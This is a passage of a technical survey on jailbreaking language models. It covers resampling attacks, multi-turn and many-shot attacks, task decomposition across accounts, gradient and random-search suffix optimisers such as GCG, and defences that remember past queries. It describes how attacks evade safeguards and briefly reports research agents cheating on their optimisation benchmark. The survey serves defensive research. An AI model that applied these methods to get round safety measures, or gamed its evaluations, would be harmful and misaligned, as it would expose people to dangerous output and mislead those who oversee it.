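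xₜ₊₁ = σ(x₁, y₁, …, xₜ, yₜ),

possibly with some randomness. The query budget is the number of messages the attacker can send. Someone who submits a single altered picture has a budget of one. Projected gradient descent tries many pictures too, but a white-box attacker runs it on a private copy of the classifier, so the defender sees at most the last of them.

### Image attacks that learn from queries

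Image researchers also studied attackers who have no private copy of the classifier. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) designed attacks for attackers who can make only a limited number of queries, see only some of the classifier's scores, or see only the label. They also made Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service, give a wrong label of their choice.

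An attacker who sees only a classifier's labels can still estimate a gradient. To make the classifier label a picture of a cat "dog", the attacker starts from a picture of a dog and submits many slightly altered copies. The share of copies labelled "dog" serves as a score. The attacker then moves the picture towards the cat in whatever direction keeps that score high, and repeats these steps.

Finding an adversarial perturbation from a model's replies alone takes thousands of nearly identical queries, which a defender can notice. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, built a defence that stores each account's queries and closes the account if a new picture is too close, on average, to the 50 most similar pictures the account has already sent. One standard attack needed about 14,700 queries per successful picture and set off the defence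 288 times, so the attacker would have needed about 288 accounts. The best attack designed against the defence used a neural network to disguise each query and still set off the defence 97 times.

This does little to deter an attacker who can open accounts cheaply. The defence in *Blacklight* (2020) therefore compares each query with those from all accounts and rejects any that are too similar. But *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) showed that the rejections help an attacker. The attacker uses the first queries to find out how different two pictures must be to get through, then keeps later queries just far enough apart. Against four defences that remember past queries, including Blacklight, this raised the success rate from almost 0% to almost 100%.

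Researchers studied image attackers who learn from replies well before jailbreaks became a subject. The queries in an image attack serve only to find one final image, whereas any reply during a jailbreak may already contain some or all of what the attacker wants.

### Trying until something works

The simplest strategy is to keep trying until a reply is harmful. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* with 159 harmful requests. For each attempt, they randomly changed capitals, scrambled letters and replaced characters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 0.6% of the requests when asked once in the original wording, 41% within 100 altered attempts and 78% within 10,000.

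Repeated attempts can make an unlikely success almost certain. If each attempt independently has a 0.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. In 10,000 attempts, it is over 99.99%.

In practice, the success rate does not rise this quickly, because some requests are much harder than others. Suppose one request in ten has a 1% chance of success per attempt and the other nine have no chance. The average is still 0.1%, but after 1,000 attempts the attacker has succeeded on only about 10% of the requests, and more attempts won't help. Attempts are therefore not independent across a set of requests. A request that has failed 500 times is probably one of the hard ones, so its next attempt is less likely to succeed than its first attempt seemed to be. The figures for Claude show the same effect. If all requests had been equally hard,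 the success rate would have risen from 41% after 100 attempts to 99.5% after 1,000.

Hughes and colleagues found that the measured success rates roughly followed a power law,

−log(ASR) = a · N^(−b),

where ASR is the attack success rate, N the number of attempts, and a and b are constants fitted for each model. The two figures for Claude imply a b of about 0.28, so ten times as many attempts roughly halve −log(ASR). Curves fitted to the first 1,000 attempts predicted the success rate at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) describes the same pattern in models that retry mathematics problems, so it is probably not peculiar to safety training.

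The chance of success also depends on the wording. When Hughes and colleagues resubmitted an altered prompt that had worked, it worked again only about 20% of the time. Suppose one wording in a hundred has a 20% chance of working and the rest have none. An attacker who sends one randomly chosen wording 100 times succeeds about 1% of the time, while one who sends 100 different wordings succeeds about 18% of the time. In their experiment on the strongest model from each of three companies, 500 altered prompts succeeded 3.5 to 22 times as often as 500 repetitions of the original.

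Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, treats the two sources of variation separately. With N wordings and M replies to each, and p for the chance that a given reply is harmful, the success rate is

ASR(N, M) = average over requests of { 1 − [ average over wordings of (1 − p)ᴹ ]ᴺ }.

Biroli's five-parameter model of how p varies, fitted to at most 100 wordings per request, predicted success rates at 10,000. It also implies that the power law is only approximate and that b slowly grows with N, so a curve fitted to a small budget will tend to underestimate the success rate at a large one. Hughes and colleagues had noticed such underestimates for the models that were easiest to jailbreak. But Biroli tested only small open models and mostly varied the prompts by adding noise to the vectors inside the model, which a chat user cannot do.

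More attempts also give the judge more chances to be wrong. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports an experiment that repeated unaltered requests. The measured success rate was 100% when the check looked only for refusal phrases, 50% when a language model judged the replies, and 42% in an informal manual review.

### Conversations, long prompts and standing instructions

With each new message, the model receives the whole conversation as one string, so a global output constraint on every string covers conversations in principle. But a user in a chat window can't write the model's side of the conversation and has to get the model to produce those replies first. The Crescendo attack does this by starting with harmless questions and moving towards the forbidden one in small steps that build on the model's answers.

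*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) compared several attacks on 50 multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology, chosen because well-protected models refused them and weak models got them wrong. Each attack could query the target model twelve times per question. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered 15.0% correctly when asked directly and 52.7% under Crescendo, a multi-turn attack, while GPT-5 went from 1.3% to 13.0%. GPT-5 still scored below random guessing because refusals counted as wrong answers. PAIR, which rewords a single prompt, did at least as well as Crescendo against both models. This test provides no evidence that several turns are better than one good prompt, although a person might lead a conversation more skilfully than the small model that ran the attacks.

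An attacker can also use many-shot jailbreaking, which places the real question after many made-up exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful questions. This needs no feedback from the model, but it combines well with resampling. Hughes and colleagues needed about 6,000 attempts to reach a 74% success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with random changes alone, and 274 to reach the same rate when they added the made-up exchanges. Computation falls by a smaller proportion than the number of attempts, because each prompt is much longer.

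A system prompt can change how often an attack succeeds even if nobody meant it to affect safety. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) prepared three kinds of attack against seven older open models that had no special system prompt. They then sent the same attack texts to those models with system prompts describing five personalities. Against Llama 2 7B, one attack succeeded on 2% of requests without a special system prompt and on 58% when the prompt described a conscientious person. The same personality made almost no difference to the other two attacks on that model. In another experiment, with a larger Llama 2 model, the success rate was 14% without a role prompt. Ordinary role prompts that users had shared online changed it by between −10 points (a software performance engineer) and +50 points (a philosophy tutor).

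In 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack, the attack succeeded more often with at least one personality than with the blank state, which has no system prompt. This is close to what chance would produce. If the blank state were interchangeable with the five personalities, one of the personalities would have the highest success rate about five times in six, or in 17.5 of 21 combinations. The result therefore doesn't show that personalities generally weaken a model. A test without a system prompt measures one case among many, and nothing suggests that it is the worst.

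Some conditions made attacks less successful. Against Llama 3.1 8B, one attack's success rate fell from 54% to as little as 2%. These falls are weaker evidence than the rises because Park and colleagues had fitted the attack texts to the blank state. An attacker who knew the system prompt could fit new texts to that prompt.

### Splitting a task into harmless questions

An attacker may not need a forbidden reply. Brown and colleagues cite a report about people who applied for remote jobs under false identities and used language models to write cover letters and answer interview questions. Honest applicants ask for the same help, and no single answer is wrong to give. These applicants committed fraud by using the answers together to seek jobs under false identities.

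In symbols, h(xᵢ, yᵢ) = 0 for every question and reply, but a combination C(y₁, …, yₖ) of the replies is harmful. A model could satisfy the global output constraint and still supply every piece. The attack works because the rule applies to each reply separately, not because the rule is poorly enforced or harmful text is vaguely defined. A stricter h that forbade the pieces would also make the model refuse the honest applicants.

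Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, therefore distinguish attackers who want a forbidden output from "inferential adversaries", who want to learn something. They measure how much a small model working for the attacker learns from a protected one. If the small model gives the correct answer to a dangerous multiple-choice question a probability of p₀ beforehand and p₁ afterwards, the leakage is

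p₁ · log(p₁ / p₀).

A rise from 0.1 to 0.9 scores about 1.98, while another ninefold rise, from 0.001 to 0.009, scores only 0.02 because the attacker still doesn't know the answer. Unlike h, this measure covers many replies at once and depends on what the attacker already knew. On biology questions, splitting with one small model leaked 0.95 on average, compared with 0.43 for PAIR. It set off the safety filters 0.34 times per attack, compared with 1.15 for PAIR.

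In Brown and colleagues' test, splitting was most useful against the model that refused most. Their improved version got 50.6% of the answers from GPT-5, while the best conventional jailbreak got 18.7%. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, which answered most questions when asked directly, the improved version did slightly worse than the jailbreaks. Splitting lowered accuracy on harmless questions compared with asking directly, so its advantage comes from avoiding refusals.

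Better models may also give attackers more useful answers to combine. In *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) had one uncensored model split each of 600 harmful goals into five questions and recombine the answers, and varied only the model that answered. Within two families of open models, the judges usually found the result more useful for the harmful goal when a larger model had answered. GPT-5.2 refused some of the questions in 19% of cases, more often than any other model, but the answers it did give were often still useful. The partial answers that OpenAI recommends for dual-use requests could help this attacker in the same way.

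Liao and colleagues also prove a bound. Let R be the probability that the combined answers are harmful, and R* the same probability if the answers came from the ideal distribution that the model learns to imitate. If Δ is the model's average excess loss per answer, then for k questions

|R − R*| ≤ √(kΔ/2).

A better model has a smaller Δ, which brings R closer to R*. But with five questions, the bound reaches 1 and becomes uninformative once Δ is 0.4, which is an excess loss of only 0.001 per token over a 400-token answer. The experiments are therefore better evidence than the theorem.

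### What a defender can do with memory

Rate limits and account bans mainly hinder resampling. A limit of 100 messages a day would make 10,000 attempts take more than three months. But neither measure does much to stop an attacker who needs only a dozen innocent-looking questions.

Developers can also patch a model once an attack is known. According to Rando and colleagues, companies often do so without announcing it, which makes research results hard to reproduce. A patch also outdates part of what an attacker has learned. But blocking one successful prompt will do little to stop resampling, since Hughes and colleagues found that resampling succeeded because the prompts varied, not because of any particular change.

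A defender has to look at several requests together to catch a task split across them. Brown and colleagues first gave a classifier each user's most recent messages, but an attacker could defeat this by asking enough harmless questions to push out the suspicious ones. The researchers then kept each user's 30 most suspicious prompts, however old. This raised the chance that the better of their two classifiers ranked a random harmful case above a random harmless one from 71% to 86%. Adding harmless questions still caused many more false alarms.

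This requires the defender to know which requests come from the same person. *TwinGate* (2026) points out that an attacker who spreads the questions over several identities in effect resets the defender's memory. Liao and colleagues propose searching all past sessions for questions that could serve the same hidden goal, much as Blacklight compares pictures across accounts. Questions are harder to screen this way than pictures because honest users ask the same questions as attackers, whereas they rarely send thousands of near-copies of one picture.

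*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows how hard it can be to detect an attacker who splits a harmful task across several accounts. Suppose three accounts each ask for one piece of a harmful program. They may belong to one attacker or to three strangers. If the requests, accounts and times are identical in both cases, any monitor that has only this information must treat both cases alike.

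If attackers and honest users look alike in this way and nobody retries, the lowest possible attack success rate is

1 − B/D,

where B is the expected number of honest requests blocked and D the number that the defender would have to block to stop every attack. Sun and colleagues built 91 harmful programming tasks that needed 365 pieces in total. With one honest request for each piece, D is 91, since blocking one piece of each task is enough. Stopping every attack would thus mean refusing about 25% of the honest requests for these pieces. If such requests made up 1% of all traffic, this would be only 0.25% of traffic, but the refusals would all fall on people with legitimate work in the area.

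The defender does much better if honest users have long-standing accounts and attackers use new ones, because it can be stricter with new accounts. Retries remove this advantage. Suppose an attacker needs all three pieces of a task and each request has a 50% chance of getting through. The attacker succeeds 12.5% of the time with one attempt per piece and about 91% with up to five. An attacker that learned only from whether the service allowed or blocked its requests reached a success rate of 99.4%, compared with 47.2% for one that always used the same approach. The defender learns much less from the same decisions, since it can't tell whether a blocked request came from an attacker or an honest user.

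Sun and colleagues tested ten defences, and none stopped the attacks while blocking at most 1% of honest requests for the same pieces and 0.5% of other traffic. But they assume an attacker who can freely open unlinkable accounts, and a service that checks identities or charges for new accounts makes that harder.

### What the defender should limit

| Unit of security | What the defender limits | How an attacker gets around it |
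|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The chance of a harmful reply to one message | Sends many messages |
| Conversation | The harm from all replies in one conversation | Starts a new conversation |
| Account | What one account can collect | Opens more accounts |
| Cost | What an attacker can achieve with given money, time and accounts | Spends more, or finds a cheaper attack |

Each of the first three units leaves out something that an attacker can do cheaply. Cost includes all of it, and can be estimated for a simple attack. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the attacker needs 1/p attempts on average. Let c be the price of an attempt, f the share of attempts that lead to a ban, and A the cost of a new account. The expected cost of one success is then

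(c + f · A) / p.

With p = 0.001 and one cent per attempt, the expected cost is $10 without bans. If one attempt in ten leads to a ban and a new account costs $10, the expected cost rises to about $1,010. Bans therefore make the attack about a hundred times as expensive, even though the model is no better at refusing. The account cost A may be much lower for criminals who use stolen keys to other people's accounts.

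Image researchers made a similar change in how they count queries. In *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (2023), Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr argued that a query the service flags as bad hurts an attacker more than one it accepts, because it can lead to throttling or suspension. They redesigned existing attacks to make between 1.5 and 7.3 times fewer flagged queries. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) objects that even a few hundred flagged queries are more than enough to alert a defender. Unflagged queries still matter, because some stealthy attacks make millions of them for every hundred flagged ones, according to *Rewriting the Budget* (2025).

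As with malware detectors, whether a cost deters an attacker depends on what the attacker stands to gain. A cost estimate based on known attacks is an upper limit, because someone may find a cheaper attack. If the attacker splits a task into about a dozen questions, f is close to zero, so the attack costs a few cents unless the service can link the attacker's accounts or make new ones expensive.

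## Why searching over tokens is harder than searching over pixels

An attacker with a private copy of a model can test prompts without contacting the company, so the search is limited only by computation, not by account bans or rate limits. Attacking an image classifier this way takes little computation, because the attacker can use one gradient to work out how to adjust every pixel at once. A prompt can only change by whole tokens, and gradients are much less reliable for predicting the effects of those changes.

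### Gradients and token swaps

An embedding is the vector that a language model looks up for a token. Suppose an attacker chooses a loss L that is low when the reply begins the way they want. They can compute the gradient of L with respect to the embedding at any position to find the direction in which a tiny change to that embedding would lower L fastest.

An attacker searching over tokens can't make a tiny change. Each position has to hold one of perhaps 32,000 tokens with fixed embeddings, and usually none of them is a short distance away in the direction the gradient indicates. A pixel's colour value, by contrast, can move by one step out of 255, which is close enough to a continuous change for the gradient to be reliable.

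The attacker can still use the gradient to guess what a swap would do. If e is the embedding of the current token and e_v that of a candidate v, the first-order estimate, which treats the loss as a straight line, is

L(e_v) ≈ L(e) + ∇L(e) · (e_v − e).

The predicted change in loss from replacing one token with another is the gradient dotted with the difference between the two tokens' embeddings. These products take little computation once the attacker has the gradient, so one backward pass is enough to predict the effect of every possible replacement at every position.

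Many of the predictions are wrong because the gradient describes the loss only near e. Suppose embeddings had a single dimension, the loss were e² − e, and the current token were at 0, where the gradient is −1. For a token at 0.4, the predicted fall in loss is 0.4 and the actual fall is 0.24. For a token at 3, the predicted fall is 3, but the loss rises by 6. An attacker who trusted the estimate would choose the token at 3 and raise the loss instead of lowering it.

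In this example the error is the square of the distance moved, so it is 9 for the far token and 0.16 for the near one. For a move of 0.01, which is closer to the size of one step in an image attack, the error would be 0.0001.

Real embeddings have thousands of dimensions, which adds another problem. *TAO-Attack* (Xu, Li et al., 2026) points out that the dot product doesn't separate direction from distance. Say the loss falls fastest in the direction (1, 0), and two candidate tokens differ from the current one by (2, 5) and (1, 0.1). The estimate favours the first by 2 to 1, although most of that move is sideways, where the gradient gives no information about what a large step will do. *TAO-Attack* therefore keeps only candidates that lie roughly in the right direction before comparing distances. This wouldn't help in the one-dimensional example, where both tokens lie in exactly the right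 direction and one is too far away.

Because the estimate is inaccurate, attackers use it to shortlist tokens, then run the model to find out which swaps work. *Improved Generation of Adversarial Examples Against Safety-aligned LLMs* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2024) observes that if the estimate were accurate, an attacker could simply take the token with the best prediction.

### Greedy coordinate gradient

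The best-known attack of this kind is greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), from Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. It searches for a suffix that makes the opening words of a compliant answer likely. According to *Exploiting the Index Gradients for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (2024), it descends from HotFlip, a 2018 method that swapped in the token with the best gradient value, and AutoPrompt, a 2020 method that sampled from a shortlist. GCG works as follows, with the settings that Zou and colleagues used:

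1. Start with any suffix of 20 tokens.
2. Compute the gradient at all 20 positions. For each position, shortlist the 256 tokens with the best predicted change in loss. This gives 5,120 possible swaps.
3. Draw 512 of these swaps at random.
4. Run the model on each of the 512 altered prompts and compute the exact loss.
5. Make the swap with the lowest loss, and return to step 2. Stop after 500 steps.

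In the one-dimensional example, GCG would put both tokens on its shortlist, compute the loss for each, and choose the token at 0.4 because it lowers the loss while the other raises it. The gradient only has to be accurate enough to put some useful tokens on the shortlist. Because GCG greedily makes the best single swap at each step, it can miss two swaps that help only in combination.

AutoPrompt differs from GCG mainly in picking one position in advance at each step and testing swaps only there. This difference had a large effect. Zou and colleagues gave both methods the same number of evaluations and tested whether they could make a model output an exact harmful text, on average 16 tokens long. GCG succeeded on 88% of the texts with Vicuna 7B, an open chat model, and 57% with Llama 2 7B, compared with 25% and 3% for AutoPrompt.

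### The cost of a search

With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10^90 possible 20-token suffixes. A GCG run evaluates 512 of them at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in total. Even testing every possible single-token swap would take about 640,000 evaluations per step, 1,250 times as many as GCG makes.

Boreiko and colleagues estimate two operations per parameter per token. At that rate, evaluating a 70-token prompt on a model with eight billion parameters takes about 1.1 × 10¹² operations, and the whole run takes about 2.9 × 10¹⁷. *TROPT* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2026), a study and software library for comparing such optimisers, gives almost the same figure, about 3 × 10¹⁷, for one run of the original GCG on recent open models.

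An image attack on a language model of the same size needs one gradient per step and no shortlist. If a gradient step takes three times as much computation as an ordinary evaluation, 500 steps take about 1.7 × 10¹⁵ operations, less than 1% of the GCG run. This estimate assumes the image takes up about as much of the model's input as the text did, and it ignores the part of the model that processes the image.

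In *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023) attacked the same model with the same loss, once through an image and once through 32 tokens of text, for 5,000 steps each. The text search, which used AutoPrompt, took about 12 times as much computation and ended with a higher loss. It even did worse than an image attack that could change each colour value by no more than 16/255.

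Pixels are easier to search than tokens because an attacker can change an image in small steps, each of which has roughly the effect that the gradient predicts. This is true even though there are far more possible images than token strings. Qi and colleagues calculated that a picture of 224 by 224 pixels has about 10^362,507 possible versions, while 32 tokens from a vocabulary of 10,000 allow only 10^128 strings.

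### Robust models or weak attacks

Before GCG, text attacks on chat models mostly failed, and it was unclear why. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues tried two of the best optimisers of the time, ARCA and GBDA, on Vicuna. The attacker could insert 30 tokens into a conversation and had to get a particular toxic phrase into the reply. ARCA succeeded at most 8% of the time and GBDA at most 1%. On GPT-2, an older model without safety training, ARCA had reached 84%. Either safety training had made Vicuna robust, or the optimisers were too weak to find prompts that would have worked.

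To find out which, Carlini and colleagues built test problems that they knew had a solution:

1. Take a short piece of text from Wikipedia that GPT-2 almost always continues in the same way. After "Barack", for example, it nearly always outputs "Obama".
2. Put many different token sequences in front of the text, up to a million of them, and record what the model outputs. Some sequences change the continuation. If the text before "Barack" contains an opening bracket, the model may close the bracket instead.
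3. Choose a very rare output, with a probability of about one in a million.
4. Ask an optimiser to find any sequence that produces this output.

Because the optimisers did so badly, the researchers also let them use more tokens than the known solution had.

| Tokens available to the optimiser | Brute force | ARCA | GBDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| As many as in the known solution | 100% | 11.1% | 3.1% |
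| Twice as many | 100% | 14.6% | 6.2% |
| Five times as many | 100% | 25.8% | 8.8% |
| Ten times as many | 100% | 30.6% | 9.5% |

Brute force scores 100% by design, since the test contains only problems it had already solved. This score does not make it a good attack in general. A million random tries may well hit something that occurs once in a million, but have almost no chance of hitting something that occurs once in a trillion.

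The low scores are informative because a working prompt certainly exists for each of these problems, so every failure is due to the optimiser. GPT-2 also had no safety training that could have made it robust. When an attack on Vicuna fails, there may be no working prompt to find. If an optimiser misses about nine in ten solutions on an easy model, its failure to find one on a harder model is very little evidence that the harder model is robust.

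The test removed a reason to think Vicuna had no prompts of this kind, but it did not show that Vicuna had any. Zou and colleagues provided that evidence later that year, when they used GCG to get Vicuna 7B to attempt 99 of 100 harmful requests.

### Images as input to language models

Carlini and colleagues had another reason to suspect that the optimisers were at fault. Many language models also accept images. In the open models of that time, an image encoder turned the image into a series of vectors, which the language model processed alongside the text embeddings. An attacker with the weights can compute a gradient from the reply back to the pixels, then use projected gradient descent as they would against a classifier.

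The attack on Mini GPT-4, LLaVA and LLaMA Adapter started from random noise, with no real limit on how far the pixels could move. Within 500 steps, it made every model produce the chosen toxic text every time, and it needed only small changes to the pixels. Mini GPT-4 used an unmodified Vicuna as its language model, so the safety training that had seemed to hold against text attacks failed once the attacker could search over pixels.

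This is strong evidence that the model could produce harmful replies, but it doesn't quite prove that a string of text could elicit them. An image encoder can output vectors that don't match any token, so there could be adversarial images with no equivalent text prompt. Carlini and colleagues therefore only conjecture that better text attacks would succeed against safety-trained models too.

Qi and colleagues compared image and text attacks by optimising each on 66 derogatory sentences, then combining it with 40 harmful instructions not used in the optimisation. MiniGPT-4 complied with requests for disinformation 48.9% of the time with an ordinary picture, 91.1% with the unrestricted adversarial image and 68.9% with the adversarial text. For requests about violence and crime, the rates were 50.1%, 84.0% and 24.0%, so the adversarial text made the model less likely to comply. On a larger automated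 test of toxic language, the text did about as well as the image attack limited to 16/255. Qi and colleagues warned that better text optimisers might narrow the gap.

### How far text attacks have caught up

Against models from 2023, text attacks now succeed almost as often as image attacks. Li and colleagues changed how the gradient flows back through the network, using a technique from image attacks on models whose weights the attacker doesn't have. On Llama 2 7B, this raised the share of exact matches with the target words from 54% with GCG to 87%, and the share of requests that got a harmful reply from 38% to 68%. In Xu and colleagues' 2026 tests on the same model, GCG succeeded on 54% of requests, and two newer methods succeeded on all of them. One of the two was their own method, which has a special rule about direction. The other has no such rule, so the rule isn't necessary to reach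 100%.

Newer models are less encouraging for the attacker. Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, attacked three models both by changing the embeddings directly and by swapping tokens with GCG. Someone using a chat window cannot send arbitrary embeddings, but the comparison separates the difficulty of the search from the robustness of the model. These are their success rates on requests from HarmBench:

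| Attack | Llama 2 7B (2023) | Qwen2.5-3B (2024) | Qwen3-4B (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten gradient steps on the embeddings | 49.3% | 72.1% | 35.6% |
| Token swaps with GCG | 17.2% | 49.4% | 5.0% |

The embedding attack succeeds more often than GCG on every model and takes less time. The gap may be slightly wider than it looks, because the embedding tests left out requests that the models answered without any attack. But GCG's low success rates partly reflect a short search. It ran for only about five to ten seconds per request in this study, and its original settings would take far longer on ordinary hardware. A 5% success rate for GCG on Qwen3-4B would therefore be a poor reason to call that model robust.

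### Searching over mixtures of tokens

An attacker can get around this problem by making text continuous during the search. In a continuous relaxation, each position holds a weight for every token in the vocabulary, and the model receives the weighted average of the tokens' embeddings. The attacker adjusts the weights by gradient descent, in small steps as with an image, and at some point has to convert the mixture at each position back into a real token.

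That last step can undo the gain. In the one-dimensional example, the loss e² − e has its minimum of −0.25 at 0.5. Suppose the optimiser gets there with a mixture of five parts of the token at 0 and one part of the token at 3. If the attacker keeps the token with the largest weight, which is the one at 0, the loss returns to where it started. Choosing the token whose embedding is nearest to 0.5 works much better here, giving the token at 0.4 and a loss of −0.24. But a real suffix has 20 positions, each rounding shifts the input a little, and the shifts can interact.

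Two early relaxations, GBDA and PEZ, produced none of the exact harmful texts in Zou and colleagues' test, even though each ran 16 searches at once and kept the best. They also trailed most other methods in Ben-Tov and Sharif's comparison of 14 optimisers, which gave each method up to 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per run on four recent open models. Later relaxations have done better because they bring the mixture closer to real tokens during the search.

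### Searching without gradients

If the gradient is a poor guide, an attacker might search without it. In random search, the attacker changes some tokens at random, computes the loss, keeps the change if the loss has fallen, and repeats. This requires the model's output token probabilities but not its weights. Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024), in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, found suffixes this way even when a company's service revealed probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens, as with GPT-4 models. Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard (2026), in *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors*, also search using only a model's output scores, and they use no handwritten prompt.

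Ben-Tov and Sharif tested how much the gradient contributes. They ranked 14 optimisers by the lowest loss each reached. PAL is a variant of GCG that samples swaps slightly differently, and RAL is PAL with the gradient replaced by random numbers. PAL's average rank was about 3, GCG's about 4.5 and RAL's about 5, and only differences above 1.48 were statistically significant. RAL therefore did about as well as GCG without using the gradient.

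The gradient is still useful. PAL and RAL differ only in the gradient, and PAL did significantly better. Li and colleagues also improved results by modifying the gradient. Most of the search's success comes from evaluating candidates exactly, and a better shortlist provides better candidates to evaluate. But the shortlist doesn't have to be very precise. Ciosek and colleagues replaced GCG's gradient with a rough prediction from the model's internal activations, and the success rate barely changed, from 49.4% to 50.9% on Qwen2.5-3B and from 17.2% to 19.4% on Llama 2.

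Some of the success of random search comes from a handwritten template rather than from the search. PRS, the strongest attack in Boreiko and colleagues' tests, uses a template from Andriushchenko and colleagues. When Ben-Tov and Sharif put this template into an otherwise standard attack on Gemma 3, every resulting prompt scored above 60% on requests that the search had not used, the best result of any change they tried. Further tests showed that this result came mainly from the template and not from the optimised tokens.

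### Optimisers designed by AI agents

Panfilov, Romov and colleagues (2026), in *Claudini*, used AI agents to improve the optimisers that search for jailbreaks, rather than to write jailbreaks directly. The agent, which was Claude Opus 4.6 in most experiments, received the code and results of 33 earlier methods. It then repeatedly wrote a new optimiser, ran it with a fixed amount of computation, looked at the loss and tried to improve on it.

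The first target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open model from OpenAI that checks whether a message is safe under a given policy. The attack had to make it classify harmful requests as safe. The agents developed their optimisers on one request, and the researchers tested these optimisers on 40 others about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The best earlier method succeeded on 48% of the 40 requests, while the best optimisers from two separate runs succeeded on 75% and 80%.

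These two figures are probably a little too high, because the researchers picked the best of about 100 versions from each run by its score on the same 40 requests. They picked the best earlier method the same way, but from only 33. This difference in selection can't explain the whole lead of 13 requests out of 40.

In the second experiment, the agents never saw the final target. They developed optimisers on three older open models by trying to make them output ten randomly chosen tokens, a task unrelated to safety. The researchers then ran these optimisers on Meta-SecAlign-70B, which its developers had trained to resist prompt injection. Each attack placed a suffix in the untrusted part of the input and tried to make the model output the word "Hacked" instead of following the user's instruction. The best agent-designed optimisers succeeded on all 50 test cases, while the best earlier method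 succeeded on 82%, even with automatically tuned settings. On a smaller, eight-billion-parameter version of the model, the best agent-designed optimiser succeeded on 92%.

The agents' search methods transferred from one model to another, but the suffixes did not have to, since the optimiser ran afresh on Meta-SecAlign and used its gradients. Getting a model to produce a single harmless word is also easier than making an agent send someone's files to a stranger. Even so, the result reflects badly on the defence, because its developers had trained it against injections and a method not designed to target it succeeded every time.

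Most of the progress came from combining and tuning published ideas. Panfilov and colleagues found little that was fundamentally new, mainly ways to restart a stuck search. When Claude began with only GCG and internet access, its best loss on one model was 2.12, compared with 0.12 when it had the whole collection. The agents also sometimes cheated. One began lengthening the suffix beyond the limit and trying many random starting points to get a lucky result, which improved its score in development but not on new cases.

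Panfilov and colleagues regard the results as a lower bound on what research agents can do. If recombining known methods can raise a success rate from 48% to 80%, a defence that withstood every published attack may have withstood only attacks that nobody had tuned well.

### What the search costs, and whom it protects

Searching over tokens takes more computation than searching over pixels, but it is still cheap. On a graphics processor that carries out 10¹⁴ operations per second and rents for $2 an hour, a GCG run of 3 × 10¹⁷ operations would take 50 minutes and cost less than $2. The attack on Meta-SecAlign-70B was limited to 10¹⁸ operations, which would take under three hours at the same speed.

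An attacker can also search for one suffix and reuse it on many requests. Zou and colleagues optimised a single suffix on 25 harmful requests at once, then added it to 100 new ones. It worked on 98% of the new requests with Vicuna and 84% with Llama 2.

People who attack an open-weight model have little reason to search over tokens, since they can fine-tune away its refusals or write the first words of its reply. *Sockpuppetting* (2026) compares the processor time that attacks need on three open models, and lists hours for suffix searches and zero for attacks that only write the start of the reply. The difficulty of searching over tokens therefore does not protect a model against an attacker who has its weights. If the model accepts images, the attacker may also be able to avoid the token search by searching over pixels instead.

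When a company keeps its model's weights private, the attacker has no gradients, which makes the attack harder for a reason separate from the discreteness of text. If the service also hides token probabilities, the attacker can't run a random search on the model either. The attacker must then search on an open model and hope that the suffix also works on the private one, or write prompts by hand. Panfilov and colleagues cite their optimisers' need for gradients as one reason they see limited potential for serious misuse.

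Computing time matters more to researchers and developers, who need many attacks, than to a criminal, who may need only one. At the speeds assumed above, 10,000 GCG runs would take about 8,300 hours of processor time, compared with about 47 hours for 10,000 image attacks of 500 steps each. A tester with limited computing time may stop the search early or use a weaker optimiser, and either choice makes the model look more robust than it is.

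## Stand-ins for harm: target phrases and automated judges

Any search for an attack needs a number that shows whether one input is better than another. Image attackers usually use the loss −log p, where log is the natural logarithm and p is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. CIFAR-10 has ten labels, so if the loss is above 2.3, p is below one in ten and some other label must be more probable, which means the classifier is wrong. If the loss is below 0.69, p is above one half and the classifier is right. Raising the loss far enough therefore guarantees a misclassification, which is also what researchers count as a successful attack.

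Nobody can compute how likely a model is to give a harmful reply, so jailbreak attackers usually search for a prompt that makes the model begin by agreeing. Researchers then use an automated judge to classify the whole reply as harmful or not. Both the opening and the judge's verdict are stand-ins for harm, and either can be wrong.

### The real goal and its substitute

Let x be a harmful request and x′ the prompt that the attacker sends. The attacker wants to maximise

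P(harm | x′) = Σ Pr(y | x′), summed over all replies y with h(x, y) = 1.

*AdvPrefix* (Zhu, Amos and colleagues, 2024) calls this the oracle objective. It is Kapoor and colleagues' harmful reachability without a limit on length, so nobody can compute it exactly either. Sampling doesn't help much. If a prompt gets a harmful reply once in 10,000 tries, a hundred replies will probably all be harmless. A hundred replies to a prompt twice as likely to get a harmful reply will probably all be harmless too, so the search would usually have no evidence of which prompt is better.

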